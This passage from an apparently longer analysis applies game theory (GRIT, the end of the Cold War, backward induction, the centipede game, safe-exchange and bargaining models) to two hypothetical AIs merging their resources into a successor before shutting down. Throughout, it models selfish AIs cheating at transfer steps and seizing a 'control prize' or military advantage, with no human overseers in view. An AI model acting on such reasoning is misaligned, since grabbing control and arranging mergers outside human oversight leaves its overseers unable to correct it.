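Long before these experiments, the psychologist Charles Osgood designed a programme of small concessions for the United States and the Soviet Union, which he described in a 1962 book and called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, then makes a series of small concessions on a schedule published in advance. It invites the rival to reciprocate but continues for a while even if the rival does not. The rival must be able to check that each concession is real. If the rival reciprocates, the concessions grow. If the rival takes advantage of one, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance, then resumes making concessions. Throughout, the first side keeps enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

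GRIT begins with unilateral concessions, unlike a merger in which each side concedes only if the other does. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends both approaches, holding that rivals can overcome distrust through unilateral concessions or through a series of agreements that test good faith at limited risk. However, *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) uses a model to show that when a state reliably rewards cooperation, hostile states also have a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about what they want. A less reciprocal policy provides better evidence but gives up some cooperation in the meantime. Two AIs that match each other's concessions exactly might therefore complete many steps and learn rather little about each other's intentions.

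GRIT also assumes that mistrust is the obstacle. In May 1955, the two superpowers came close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. American documents released later suggest that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. If one side prefers continued rivalry to mutual disarmament, proof of the other's good faith will not change its choice.

### Gorbachev's concessions

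The end of the Cold War is the main historical case of rivals building trust through concessions. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985 and began with unilateral arms control measures. In December 1987, he and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished an entire class of nuclear missiles. In their preface to a volume on the treaty, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker call it a decisive step towards ending the Cold War. Gorbachev then withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, announced large cuts to conventional forces in Europe, and in 1989 let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

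Kydd, who devotes a chapter of the 2005 book to this period, interprets these acts as costly signals. A Soviet Union bent on expansion would have lost too much by giving up its military advantages and its hold on Eastern Europe, so Western governments could reasonably conclude that it was a security seeker. The order of events also fits the model, since the early concessions were fairly safe and the later ones much riskier.

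The political scientists who recommend starting with domestic reform give a different account. Between 1985 and 1987, Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile, made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate, and introduced glasnost (openness) and perestroika (economic restructuring). These changes were revolutionary by Soviet standards rather than a small start, but the United States could do little to exploit them. In this account, they raised Western trust enough to make riskier arms agreements possible. Reforms need not be liberal to build trust. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, economic reforms imposed from above restored American confidence in the country as an ally.

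These accounts are hard to choose between because domestic reforms and foreign concessions overlapped, and one case cannot separate their effects. Trust may not have been decisive, either. Some historians credit the Western military build-up, and if it forced the Soviet Union to retreat, the concessions are weaker evidence of good intentions. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on how American and Soviet decision makers saw each other between 1985 and 1990, examines whether they were confident of each other's good intentions or made their agreements while still uncertain.

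Inspections did not remove the need for trust either. In *Trust or verification*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue that a state makes itself vulnerable by accepting inspection, so accepting it is an act of trust. They write that Gorbachev came to see the United States as more trustworthy partly because close advisers influenced him and partly because he understood that mutual fear was driving the arms race.

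The most important limit of this case as a guide to mergers is that both sides kept their nuclear deterrents. Each still had thousands of other nuclear weapons after the INF Treaty, so cheating by the other could not have left it defenceless. The treaty was also reversible, and it collapsed in 2019, after 32 years. Other concessions were much harder to undo. The Soviet Union could not easily have retaken Eastern Europe, for example, but it did not depend on the United States for its survival after losing control there. Neither superpower ever gave up its whole deterrent, as an AI does when it transfers its last resources and shuts down.

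## Why would a known last step undo all the earlier ones?

The superpowers never scheduled a final round, so each had to expect its rival to answer any cheating later. Two merging AIs both intend to shut down, so their merger has a scheduled final round, and the main objection to merging in small steps starts from this fact. The objection doesn't require either AI to be unsure about the other, and it is strongest when two selfish AIs understand each other perfectly.

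### Ten transfers

Suppose a merger has ten steps. At each step, both AIs simultaneously choose whether to transfer some resources or withhold them, and then see what the other did. A transfer lowers the giver's total by 1 and raises the other side's by 2. (The resources go to the successor, which benefits the other side by working partly for that side's goals.) Each AI cares only about its own total.

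| One step | B transfers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A withholds** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both AIs transfer at every step, each ends with 10.

At step ten, A saves 1 by withholding, whatever B does, and B can't punish A because there is no step eleven. B is in the same position, so both withhold. At step nine, the only selfish reason to transfer is to keep the other side willing to transfer at step ten. But the other side will withhold at step ten anyway, so both withhold at step nine too. The same reasoning applies to step eight and every step before it, so both AIs end with 0 instead of 10. This reasoning is called backward induction, and game theorists call the result unraveling.

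A might try to prevent this by promising to transfer for as long as B does. If B believes the promise, its best plan is to transfer nine times and withhold at step ten, for a total of 9 + 2 = 11. If A foresees that, it will want to withhold at step nine, which gives it 8 + 2 = 10 instead of the 9 it would get by waiting until step ten. B will then want to stop at step eight, and the pattern continues because each AI always wants to stop one step before the other.

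More elaborate plans fail as well. Suppose an equilibrium included at least one transfer. The AI making the last transfer could withhold it, save 1, and lose nothing afterwards, because no more transfers were coming. So this was not an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard proof that, for any known number of rounds, only constant defection by both players passes a stricter test called subgame perfection. Under this test, the players' plans must form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that the plans themselves avoid.

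Taking turns does not help selfish players either. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but the farmer who is helped first has no reason to return the help afterwards. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security". Taking turns would work if the farmers had the preferences of security seekers and knew it, because the farmer who was helped first would want to return the help, and his neighbour could safely go first.

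### A hundred smaller transfers

Dividing the merger into smaller steps doesn't stop the unraveling. Suppose there are 100 steps, and each transfer takes 0.1 from the giver and is worth 0.2 to the receiver. Full cooperation still brings each AI 10, and withholding at the last step saves only 0.1, but any saving is reason enough to withhold. Both AIs therefore withhold at step 100, which leaves them no reason to transfer at step 99. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither AI transfers or gains anything. With a million steps, withholding at the last one would save only 0.00001, and the outcome would be the same.

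Smaller steps reduce what an AI loses if it trusts its rival and the rival withholds. This helps an AI that is unsure whether its rival is trustworthy, as in Kydd's model, but not one that is sure its rival will withhold.

Players who ignore very small gains are an exception. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied firms that compete in the same market for a known number of periods. Ordinary backward induction rules out a cartel among them, but Radner assumed that each firm is content with a strategy that earns almost as much as its best response to the others. A cartel can then survive for any given length of time if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. With many firms and little time, the outcome stays close to ordinary competition.

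In the merger, each AI could plan to transfer until the other withholds, and then stop for good. By deviating from this plan, either AI could gain at most what it saves by skipping one transfer. That is 1 in a ten-step merger (a tenth of what full cooperation brings) and 0.1 in a 100-step merger (a hundredth). Two AIs that disregard gains of up to 0.1 could therefore complete the merger in 100 steps but not in ten. The plan is an epsilon-equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than some small amount, epsilon, by deviating. Withholding from the start is also an epsilon-equilibrium, so under this assumption small steps make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it.

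The mathematician John Nash had anticipated the idea about thirty years earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had asked two colleagues to play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, and Nash commented that people could not be expected to reason back through so many moves and might instead play an approximation to an equilibrium.

It is less clear why an AI would settle for an approximation. A computer can easily work back through 100 identical steps, and a maximiser of expected utility takes any gain, however small. Whether a gain looks small also depends on what it is compared with. At step 100, an AI keeps the 9.9 it has already received whatever it does next. If its rival transfers, withholding doubles its payoff from that step, from 0.1 to 0.2. Adding more steps does not always reduce the temptation either. If the final handover lets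 a cheat take control of everything, dividing the first 99 steps more finely does not reduce the gain from cheating at the end.

### A chain store and two stacks of coins

Backward induction undoes threats as well as promises. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, discusses an example by the economist Reinhard Selten in which a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a potential competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war.

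| In each town | Competitor gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town a price war would deter nobody, so the chain would share the market, and the competitor there can enter safely. Since that competitor will enter anyway, a price war in the nineteenth town is pointless too. By the same reasoning, all 20 competitors enter and the chain never fights, even though fighting early entrants to deter the rest seems worthwhile. The chain earns 40 if it shares the market everywhere, but it could fight eleven price wars and still earn 45 if the other nine competitors then stayed out.

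Selten called this a paradox because the conclusion is hard to believe. Most people would expect the threat to work, at least until late in the game. Two AIs face a version of this paradox if each threatens to answer any cheating with a war that would damage both. Whether the threat is believable depends on what the AI would gain by carrying it out.

Rosenthal's own example, now known as the centipede game, is closer to a merger because the players gain by continuing. Brandenburger (2001) describes a version with coins in *The Power of Paradox*. Ann has two stacks of coins, one worth $2 and the other $1. She can take the larger stack and leave Bob the smaller, which ends the game, or pass both to Bob. After each pass, an umpire adds $2 to one of the stacks. The table shows a version in which Ann has three turns.

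| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes on her first turn | $2 | $1 |
| Bob takes on his first turn | $1 | $4 |
| Ann takes on her second turn | $4 | $3 |
| Bob takes on his second turn | $3 | $6 |
| Ann takes on her third turn | $6 | $5 |
| Ann passes for the third time | $5 | $8 |

On her third turn, Ann prefers $6 to $5 and takes the larger stack. Bob foresees this and takes on his second turn, because he also prefers $6 to $5. The same reasoning leads Ann to take on her second turn, Bob on his first, and Ann on her first. Ann gets $2 and Bob gets $1, although both would have had at least $5 if they had kept going until her last turn.

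Rosenthal thought that players should instead treat each later move as uncertain, estimate how likely each choice is, and work backwards with those probabilities. To show that people already do this when the stakes are high, Rosenthal asked them to imagine choosing between a sure sum and a gamble on a stranger's choice. The stranger could give them $1 million and get $1, or leave both with nothing. A rational stranger would take the dollar. Yet most of the people Rosenthal asked would take a sure sum somewhat below $1 million over the gamble, even when told that the stranger was very sensible.

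A little uncertainty about the last move of the centipede can change how the whole game is played. In Rosenthal's version, the last player gains 1 by stopping. Suppose both players think this makes stopping 90% likely, and that the probability of the better choice falls towards one half as its advantage shrinks. The player who moves just before can get 8 by stopping and expects 7.3 from continuing. Stopping is better by only 0.7, so its probability falls to 78%. The player before that has even less to gain by stopping. Further back, continuing becomes the better choice, and its probability reaches 100% before the calculation gets to the first move.

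Rosenthal admits that the formula is arbitrary, and the compounding depends on the payoffs. In the ten-step merger, A gives up 1 by transferring at step nine and gains 2 if B transfers at step ten. So A should transfer at step nine only if that raises the probability of B's last transfer by more than one half, which is a large increase to expect from the chance of a single mistake. At step one, a much smaller effect could be enough, because a transfer might keep many later exchanges going.

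### What the argument takes for granted

Unraveling in the ten-step merger depends on four assumptions:

- Both AIs know which step is the last.
- Both are rational and selfish, and this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.
- Completing the merger brings nothing beyond the value of the separate transfers.
- An AI that defects loses nothing except the other side's future transfers.

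The result can change if any of these assumptions does. For example, if the sequence of steps has no known end, backward induction has nowhere to start. A large enough gain from finishing, or a large enough loss from defecting, can remove the temptation to defect at the last step.

Irreversibility strengthens the fourth assumption most directly, because the cheated side cannot recover what it transferred. Suppose A has a probability r of recovering what it has just transferred if B withholds at step ten. B then expects 2(1 − r) from withholding and 1 from transferring, so cheating tempts it only if r is below one half. If A could always take its resources back, B would gain nothing by cheating. If the transfer is irreversible, r is zero and the temptation is greatest.

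Shutdown also strengthens the first assumption, that the last step is known. Two AIs that could restart a failed merger might never be sure that a given step was the last, but an AI that has shut itself down can't take part in another round. The effective last step may also come before the last scheduled one. If the seventh transfer leaves A too weak to defend what it still has, B can cheat at step seven and take the rest by force. The unraveling then starts at step seven, because that is the last step at which A's response matters.

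Irreversibility doesn't make either AI more selfish or more certain of the other's motives, and by itself it doesn't change what they gain by finishing. Assumptions about any of these need separate support.

### After a move that should not happen

Philosophers and economists have long argued about the assumption of common knowledge. Suppose A and B are certain that both are rational and selfish, but B transfers at step one anyway. Backward induction rules this out, so it is unclear what A should expect at step two. This matters even if B never makes the transfer, because B has to consider how A would respond to one before it can judge whether withholding is its best choice.

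The usual form of the backward induction argument requires the players to believe, at the start, that they will be rational in later rounds. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden argued that the players have no justification for believing this. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) tries to repair the reasoning with a weaker assumption, that the players do not believe they will be irrational later. This is easier to defend because it requires only the absence of a belief, but it leaves open what a player should think after seeing a rival do something apparently irrational.

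Some critics think the usual assumptions contradict themselves. If an unexpected transfer would make a rational rival doubt the theory and start cooperating, a rational player could profit by making that transfer. The assumptions would then imply both that the player should always defect and that it would do better not to.

The economist Ken Binmore has made a related objection for decades. *Rationality and Backward Induction* argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what it expects would happen if it left. But the theory deems leaving irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality when planning their response. A model with no room for irrational behaviour therefore omits something essential. Binmore's example is a centipede with three moves, in which Ann is indifferent between taking and passing if Bob would pass with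 probability 1/3. With the coins above, passing would bring her 1/3 × $4 + 2/3 × $1 = $2 on average, the same as taking at once. If Bob were any more likely to pass, she should pass.

Philip Reny objects that common knowledge of rationality may not last through a game. Reny (1992), in *Common knowledge and games with perfect information*, describes a large class of games in which it cannot. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, concludes that in one such game a player can be perfectly rational to depart from backward induction if the players' shared belief in each other's rationality might break down during play. This holds even if both players start out believing that the other is rational, that the other believes the same of them, and so on.

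On the other side, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, they reach the outcome that backward induction predicts. In such a game, the players move one at a time and see every earlier move, so the theorem covers a merger in which the AIs take turns but doesn't directly cover one with simultaneous transfers. In *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, Capretta has since proved the theorem in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof.

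Aumann's original proof assumes that players would choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they know they will never reach. Critics focused on this assumption, so *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) offers a proof for the centipede that requires rational choices only at points the players do reach. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally whenever they have a turn. Suppose also that, under this assumption, play could reach Ann's second turn but go no further. Then Bob, on his first turn, knows that Ann will take the larger stack if he passes. He would get $3 by passing and $4 by taking, so he takes, and Ann never gets a second turn, contrary to the second supposition. The same reasoning rules out every turn except Ann's first.

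Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises and disputes only whether it tells us much. Aumann himself called common knowledge of rationality "an ideal condition that is rarely met in practice", and compared it to the ideal gas of physics. One of Brandenburger's examples shows how demanding the condition is. In a centipede where Ann has only two turns, she passes first and plans to take $4 on her second turn. She expects Bob to pass as well, because she thinks he sees an even chance that she will pass again. Passing would then give him an expected $4.50 (half of $3 plus half of $6), which is more than the $4 he could take. But Bob correctly expects her to take the money on her second turn, so he takes the $4 and leaves her with $1. Both players are rational, and each believes that the other is. But Ann doesn't believe that Bob is sure she is rational, and that one missing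 belief is enough for her to pass on her first turn.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement about what the theorem needs. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter show within Aumann's framework that each player has to know that the players will be rational at later decisions, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. This condition is weaker than common knowledge of rationality, but Pettit and Sugden's doubt applies directly to it, because an earlier irrational move may be the best available evidence about later moves.

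Brandenburger describes another problem: if Bob gives zero probability to Ann's passing, ordinary probability theory doesn't determine what he should believe if she passes. Models that give players fallback beliefs for such cases restore the predicted outcome in the centipede game, but not in every game. In one exception, Ann can stop at once, which pays $2 each, or she and Bob can both continue to an outcome that pays $3 each. By backward induction, both should continue. But Ann may stop because she expects Bob to stop on his turn, which would pay only $1 each. Bob may plan to stop because he expects Ann to make a mistake if he continues. They can miss the outcome both prefer even when their rationality is common belief. Two AIs that would both benefit from finishing a merger could fail to finish it in the same way.

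Aumann's theorem shows what happens when the two sides are completely confident in each other's rationality, and the critics show that a surprise may end that confidence. AIs that could inspect each other's reasoning might come closer to Aumann's ideal than people do, which would make unraveling more likely if the AIs were selfish. But if B transfers at step one, A learns that at least one of the assumptions was false. B may be a security seeker, may have made a mistake, or may be bluffing as Ann did. A has to judge which explanation is most likely before deciding whether to transfer at step two.

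## What would make the last step safe to take?

In the ten-step merger, an AI that withheld the last transfer saved 1 and lost nothing, so by backward induction both sides had a reason to cheat at every step, from the last back to the first. If an AI lost more than it gained by cheating at the last step, both sides would want to take that step, and the same reasoning would support the merger.

Four amounts decide which way it goes:

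- s is the cost of a transfer to the AI that makes it. The other side still receives 2s.
- B, the completion gain, is what each side receives only if they finish the merger.
- W, the control prize, is what an AI gains by defecting at a step that leaves it in command.
- D, the cost of defecting, is what a defector loses through conflict, retaliation or a damaged reputation.

Since B now stands for a gain, the second AI is simply A's rival.

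### A test for the last step

Suppose A expects its rival to make the last transfer. If A transfers too, it pays s, receives 2s and collects the completion gain, for a total of s + B. If A withholds, it receives 2s and the control prize but pays the cost of defecting, for a total of 2s + W − D. Transferring is at least as good when s + B ≥ 2s + W − D, which simplifies to

B + D ≥ s + W

The left side is what A gives up by cheating, and the right side is what it gains. In the original example, B, D and W were all zero and s was 1, so the last step failed the test. The table shows what A gets at the last step if its rival transfers, for other values of these variables.

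| B | D | W | s | A transfers | A withholds | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | No |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | No |

If the last step is safe for both AIs, they can plan to keep transferring until one of them withholds, and then stop for good. An AI that withholds at step nine would then lose the gain from step ten as well as B, so it has more reason to transfer at step nine than at step ten. The same is true of every earlier step, as long as none carries its own control prize.

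Passing the test does not guarantee that the merger goes ahead, because mutual withholding is still an equilibrium, as it is in the stag hunt. It would disappear only if withholding were penalized whatever the other side did, for example if an AI that withheld automatically forfeited a deposit worth more than s. The bad equilibrium does make the threat to stop believable, because an AI that expects no more transfers from its rival has no reason to make any.

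A may also be unsure whether its rival will transfer. If A thinks the rival will transfer with probability p, and A would lose no more than its own transfer if betrayed, transferring is the better choice when p is at least s/(B + D − W). Smaller steps lower this threshold, provided B + D is larger than W.

### Small steps and a small penalty

In the first two rows of the table, the only deterrent to defecting is a penalty of 0.25. Ten steps of 1 fail because the penalty is smaller than what an AI saves by defecting. A hundred steps of 0.1 succeed, and each AI ends with the full 10. If the steps are equal, the two AIs need at least 40, because no step can be larger than 0.25.

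This reverses the result for a merger without penalties, in which even a million steps made no difference. Any positive penalty D is enough to deter cheating if the steps are small enough, provided that D stays the same size as the steps shrink. If the cheated side instead retaliates in proportion to its loss, so that a defector always loses a quarter of what it saved, the defector gains by cheating however small the steps are.

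*Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) studies the same problem for software agents that trade with each other. Laws protect such agents poorly, because the agents may operate under different legal systems and can easily vanish after cheating. The paper's method splits a trade into partial deliveries and payments so that each agent always gains more from continuing the trade than from disappearing with what it has.

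For example, suppose a batch of data costs the seller 6 to produce and is worth 10 to the buyer, and they agree on a price of 8. When half the data remains, it will cost the seller 3 and is worth 5 to the buyer. Both want to continue if the buyer still owes between 3 and 5. When a tenth remains, the buyer must owe between 0.6 and 1. The room for error shrinks with the size of the remaining trade, and at the end one agent has to deliver or pay when it will get nothing more in return. It will defect if it loses nothing by doing so, but if it would lose 0.25, it will make a final payment of up to 0.25.

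Sandholm and Lesser worked out the largest safe delivery and payment at any point in a trade. They also found a fast algorithm that produces a safe sequence of deliveries whenever one exists, provided the value of each delivery doesn't depend on the others. When the values do depend on each other, no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, so the computation can become impractical as the number of items rises. The resources in a merger could easily be interdependent. A data centre is worth little without its power supply, for example, so the order in which an AI hands them over matters.

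Their approach suggests a better schedule than 40 equal steps. With D at 0.25, the last step can move at most 0.25 units. An AI that cheats one step earlier also loses the 0.25 it would have gained from the last exchange, so that step can move 0.5. The limit keeps doubling with each earlier step, to 1, then 2, and so on. Six steps of 2.25, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 therefore move all ten units. Even if D were only 0.001, this pattern would take 14 steps, compared with 10,000 equal ones.

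This nearly reverses the schedule that suits rivals who do not know each other's type. Watson's partners start small and raise the stakes because their main fear is that the other side is treacherous. Selfish AIs that know each other's preferences should begin with large steps and finish with small ones, because the temptation to defect grows as they have less future cooperation to lose. Two AIs with both problems might want small steps at the beginning and end, and larger ones in between. That would take longer, and a treacherous rival could behave well until the large middle steps, when it would be most trusted.

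All of this depends on where D comes from. In *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, Sandholm and Wang put small-step trading into a wider framework with other safeguards, such as reputation and devices that lock an item until certain conditions hold. They consider exchanges with no trusted third party, with one, and with one that steps in only if the exchange fails. Whether a safe exchange is possible depends on how much a party loses by defecting, the cost of each transfer and the escrow fees. If two AIs have no authority above them, any penalty must come from each other or from parties they hope to deal with later.

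### A gain that comes only at the end

The third row of the table needs no penalty. If finishing the merger is worth an extra 3 to each side, an AI that cheats at the last step saves 1 but loses 3. Even steps of 1 are then safe, and each AI ends with 13. The last step is now a stag hunt, in which A should transfer if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. With steps of 0.1, a one-in-thirty chance would be enough.

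However, selfish partners do not always reach a valuable goal. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns contributing to a project until they have covered its cost. They can't take contributions back, and no contract binds them to continue. The game has a unique equilibrium path, on which the partners may abandon projects that would have been worth completing.

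Suppose a project costs 5 and is worth 3 to each of two partners, A and B, so together they would gain 1. A contributes 2. B could pay the other 3 and break even, but it would do better to pay 1 and wait. A can't recover the 2 it has already paid, but it can still gain 1 by paying the last 2 for something worth 3. If it does, it will have paid 4 in all and lost 1 on the project. If A foresees this, it may decide not to contribute at all.

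The merger in the third row avoids this problem because its schedule fixes what each AI gives at every step. Neither can finish the merger alone by giving more, so neither can leave its share to the other. If the AIs renegotiated their shares during the merger, the one that had already given more would be in the weaker position, and a completion gain of 3 might not be enough for them to continue.

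Admati and Perry also examined a "subscription game", in which partners make pledges and pay only if the pledges cover the full cost. A partner that pledges first loses nothing if the other does not follow, and the outcome is efficient. In a merger, each AI could place its resources under a lock that opens for the successor only when both sides have committed everything, so no pledge would be irreversible before the end. But something has to open both locks together. If the AIs had to do it themselves, one after the other or on an agreed signal, a single step would hand over all ten units, and a completion gain of 3 would not make a step of that size safe.

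The economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews reached a more hopeful result in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000). In their model, contributors can give any amount in any period and see only the running total. The project's benefit may also jump on completion. If the contributors are patient, have similar preferences and have enough time, then in some equilibria they complete the project or come very close.

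The jump in benefit at completion matters most when everyone knows which period is the last. Suppose each unit contributed brings the contributor only half a unit of benefit. Without a jump, nobody contributes in the last period, and contributions in earlier periods then unravel too. With a jump of 3 units, a contributor will give the last 1 or 2 units if that completes the project. But contributing nothing can still be an equilibrium if the project is too large for any one contributor to complete alone.

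Only some of the benefits of completing a merger make the test easier to pass. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that deterring an enemy is expensive, and that a state may prefer a war to paying for its defences indefinitely. President Dwight Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to such a choice. Two AIs that complete a merger can stop spending resources on guarding against each other, but so can an AI that cheats and takes control. If each AI would save 2, both B and W rise by 2, and the test is no easier to pass. It becomes easier when completing the merger brings a gain that a sole winner would miss, such as the use of knowledge or skills that the rival can contribute only by cooperating.

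### A prize too large to slice away

In the last two rows of the table, finishing is worth 3 to each side, but an AI that cheats at the last step wins 5 by taking control. Cutting the cost of a step from 1 to 0.1 lowers the reward for cheating from 7 to 5.2, and at a cost of 0.00001 it is still just above 5, while the reward for transferring falls towards 3. Since W alone exceeds B + D, no number of steps will make the last one safe.

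Neither AI transfers at the last step, so neither can expect to receive the completion gain, B, and the merger unravels. To prevent this, the AIs would have to raise B + D above 5 or arrange the handover so that an AI that cheats gains less control.

Even if control cannot be shared, Powell argues that the difficulty in bargaining over it lies more in getting the loser to accept the outcome than in dividing it. In the earlier example of a war over 100 units, A could expect 48 from fighting and its rival 32. Suppose the 100 units were a single territory that only one side could hold. The two sides could draw lots instead of fighting, with A's chance set at 60%, the same as its chance of winning the war. A could then expect 60 and its rival 40, so both prefer the draw to war, but the loser has no reason to accept the result when it can still go to war.

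Powell concludes that an indivisible prize causes war only when the parties can't commit themselves to a peaceful way of awarding it. He compares a lottery for the prize to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. Two AIs could toss a coin for the decisive share of control but, like a division of the prize, this would work only if the loser couldn't go back on the deal.

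### Danger before the last step

The control prize need not come at the end. Write W_k for the prize at step k of a merger with N steps. An AI that cheats at step k loses its gains from the N − k steps still to come, as well as the completion gain and the cost of defecting. The step is safe if

s + W_k ≤ (N − k)s + B + D

At the last step N − k is zero, and this becomes the earlier test.

In the ten-step merger with s = 1, B = 3 and D = 0, suppose one step carries a prize of 7 and the others carry none. If the prize is on step four, cheating there gains 8 and loses 9, so the step is safe. If it is on step seven, cheating still gains 8 but loses only 6. The last step would be safe on its own, but the AIs never reach it. Both foresee that the merger will stop at step seven and that they will not receive the completion gain. Step six is now the last step that could happen, and since cheating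 there saves 1 and loses nothing, the unraveling starts from step six.

A small penalty would limit the damage. With D at 0.25 and steps of 0.1, a prize of 7 at step 70 out of 100 would still stop the merger there, but the first 69 steps would be safe without any completion gain. The two AIs would end up partly merged, each having gained 6.9.

On these numbers, the AIs should schedule the dangerous exchange for one of the first five steps, while each still has a lot to lose. But they will know least about each other's intentions at the start, and an AI that misjudged its rival would lose the most then.

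A prize in the middle of a merger could come from a change in relative power. Suppose each AI begins with ten units of military resources and hands over one at each step. If one of them cheats at the first step, it has ten units against nine. If it cheats at the ninth, it has two against one, and at the tenth it has one against none. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, uses a formula that turns such ratios into chances of victory. A side with a share x of the total resources wins with probability

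xᵃ / (xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ)

where a higher value of a makes a small lead more decisive. The table assumes that the successor stays out of the fight.

| Step at which one AI cheats | Resources left (cheat : other) | Cheat's chance if a = 1 | Cheat's chance if a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 : 9 | 53% | 63% |
| 4 | 7 : 6 | 54% | 68% |
| 7 | 4 : 3 | 57% | 81% |
| 9 | 2 : 1 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 1 : 0 | 100% | 100% |

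When small leads are decisive, cheating becomes attractive well before the end. Smaller steps make it less attractive. If the AIs hand over a tenth of a unit at a time, a cheat with 4 units left faces a rival with 3.9, and its chance of winning is only 53% even when a is 5. But smaller steps don't change the last row, because an AI that has transferred everything has nothing left to fight with. The cheat's gain at that point depends on whether the little it kept back is enough to seize the successor.

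### Shifts too large to bargain over

Fearon mainly asked whether states can bargain peacefully over something that makes its owner stronger. In his model, one state proposes a new division of territory in every period, and the other accepts or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. Every concession weakens the second state and invites another demand, so it would seem sensible for that state to fight at once.

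Fearon shows that the states never fight if they can divide the territory as finely as they like and their chances of winning change smoothly with it. The first state always demands the most that its opponent would give up rather than fight. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that the harm a war does to the second state equals the value of holding the whole territory for one period. The first state then takes 1% of the territory in each period. If land had no effect on power, it would take 10% at once and then stop.

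The outcome is peaceful but unfair. If the second state starts with half the territory, it disappears after 50 periods without ever losing enough at one time to make a war worthwhile. Fearon finds that this depends on how much territory affects the chances of winning. When a small lead in territory greatly improves a side's chances, the side that starts ahead gradually absorbs the other, but when it improves them only slightly, most starting positions lead to a stable and roughly equal division.

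A merger in small steps could go wrong in the same quiet way. If what A hands over at each step is worth slightly more in a fight than what its rival hands over, A may find no single step worth resisting until it is too weak to resist. Small steps limit what an AI can lose to a sudden betrayal, but they protect it less against a rival that takes slightly too much each time. The AIs would have to make sure that what they hand over at each step is equal in military value, which can be quite different from its value to the successor.

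War occurs again in Fearon's model if a small concession causes a sudden jump in power. Suppose two states each hold one bank of a river. The whole territory is worth 1 per period, or 10 if held forever at a discount factor of 0.9, and a war costs each side 0.5. The first state currently has a 60% chance of winning. It expects 5.5 from war and only 5 from keeping its half forever, so it wants more land. A permanent 60–40 split would give the states 6 and 4, which both prefer to the 5.5 and 3.5 they expect from war.

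But the extra land lies across the river, and holding it would make the first state certain to win any later war. The first state could then demand everything. The second state would have 0.4 for one period and nothing afterwards, so it fights now. The first state would be willing to promise to stop at 60%, but nothing would hold it to that promise later.

Patience makes this worse. Fearon finds that if the states can trade territory only in fixed pieces, sufficiently patient ones will fight rather than give a dissatisfied opponent even one piece, however small the pieces are, because the loss of power is permanent and the benefit of avoiding a war comes only once. An AI that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present might therefore need extremely small steps, and some resources can't be divided that finely.

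In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump in power can lead to war between very patient states. Powell traces part of this result to how the model measures the losses from war, which become negligible next to an endless stream of future benefits. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction d of those benefits, and the dissatisfied state is not the one making the offers, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee a war between very patient states. For a war that destroys a fifth of the benefits, that is 25 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a jump of any size can still be enough when the dissatisfied state makes the offers, because the other state gets none of what is saved by avoiding war to offset its loss.

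Powell's more general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the war over 100 units, the surplus is the 20 units that fighting would destroy. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 60% to 90%. A could then expect 72 from fighting, so it would accept no less, leaving at most 28 for its rival. A patient rival would rather fight now, when it can expect 32. The shift is worth 24 to A, more than the surplus of 20. If A's chance rose only to 80%, the rival could get up to 36, and the two could still reach a deal.

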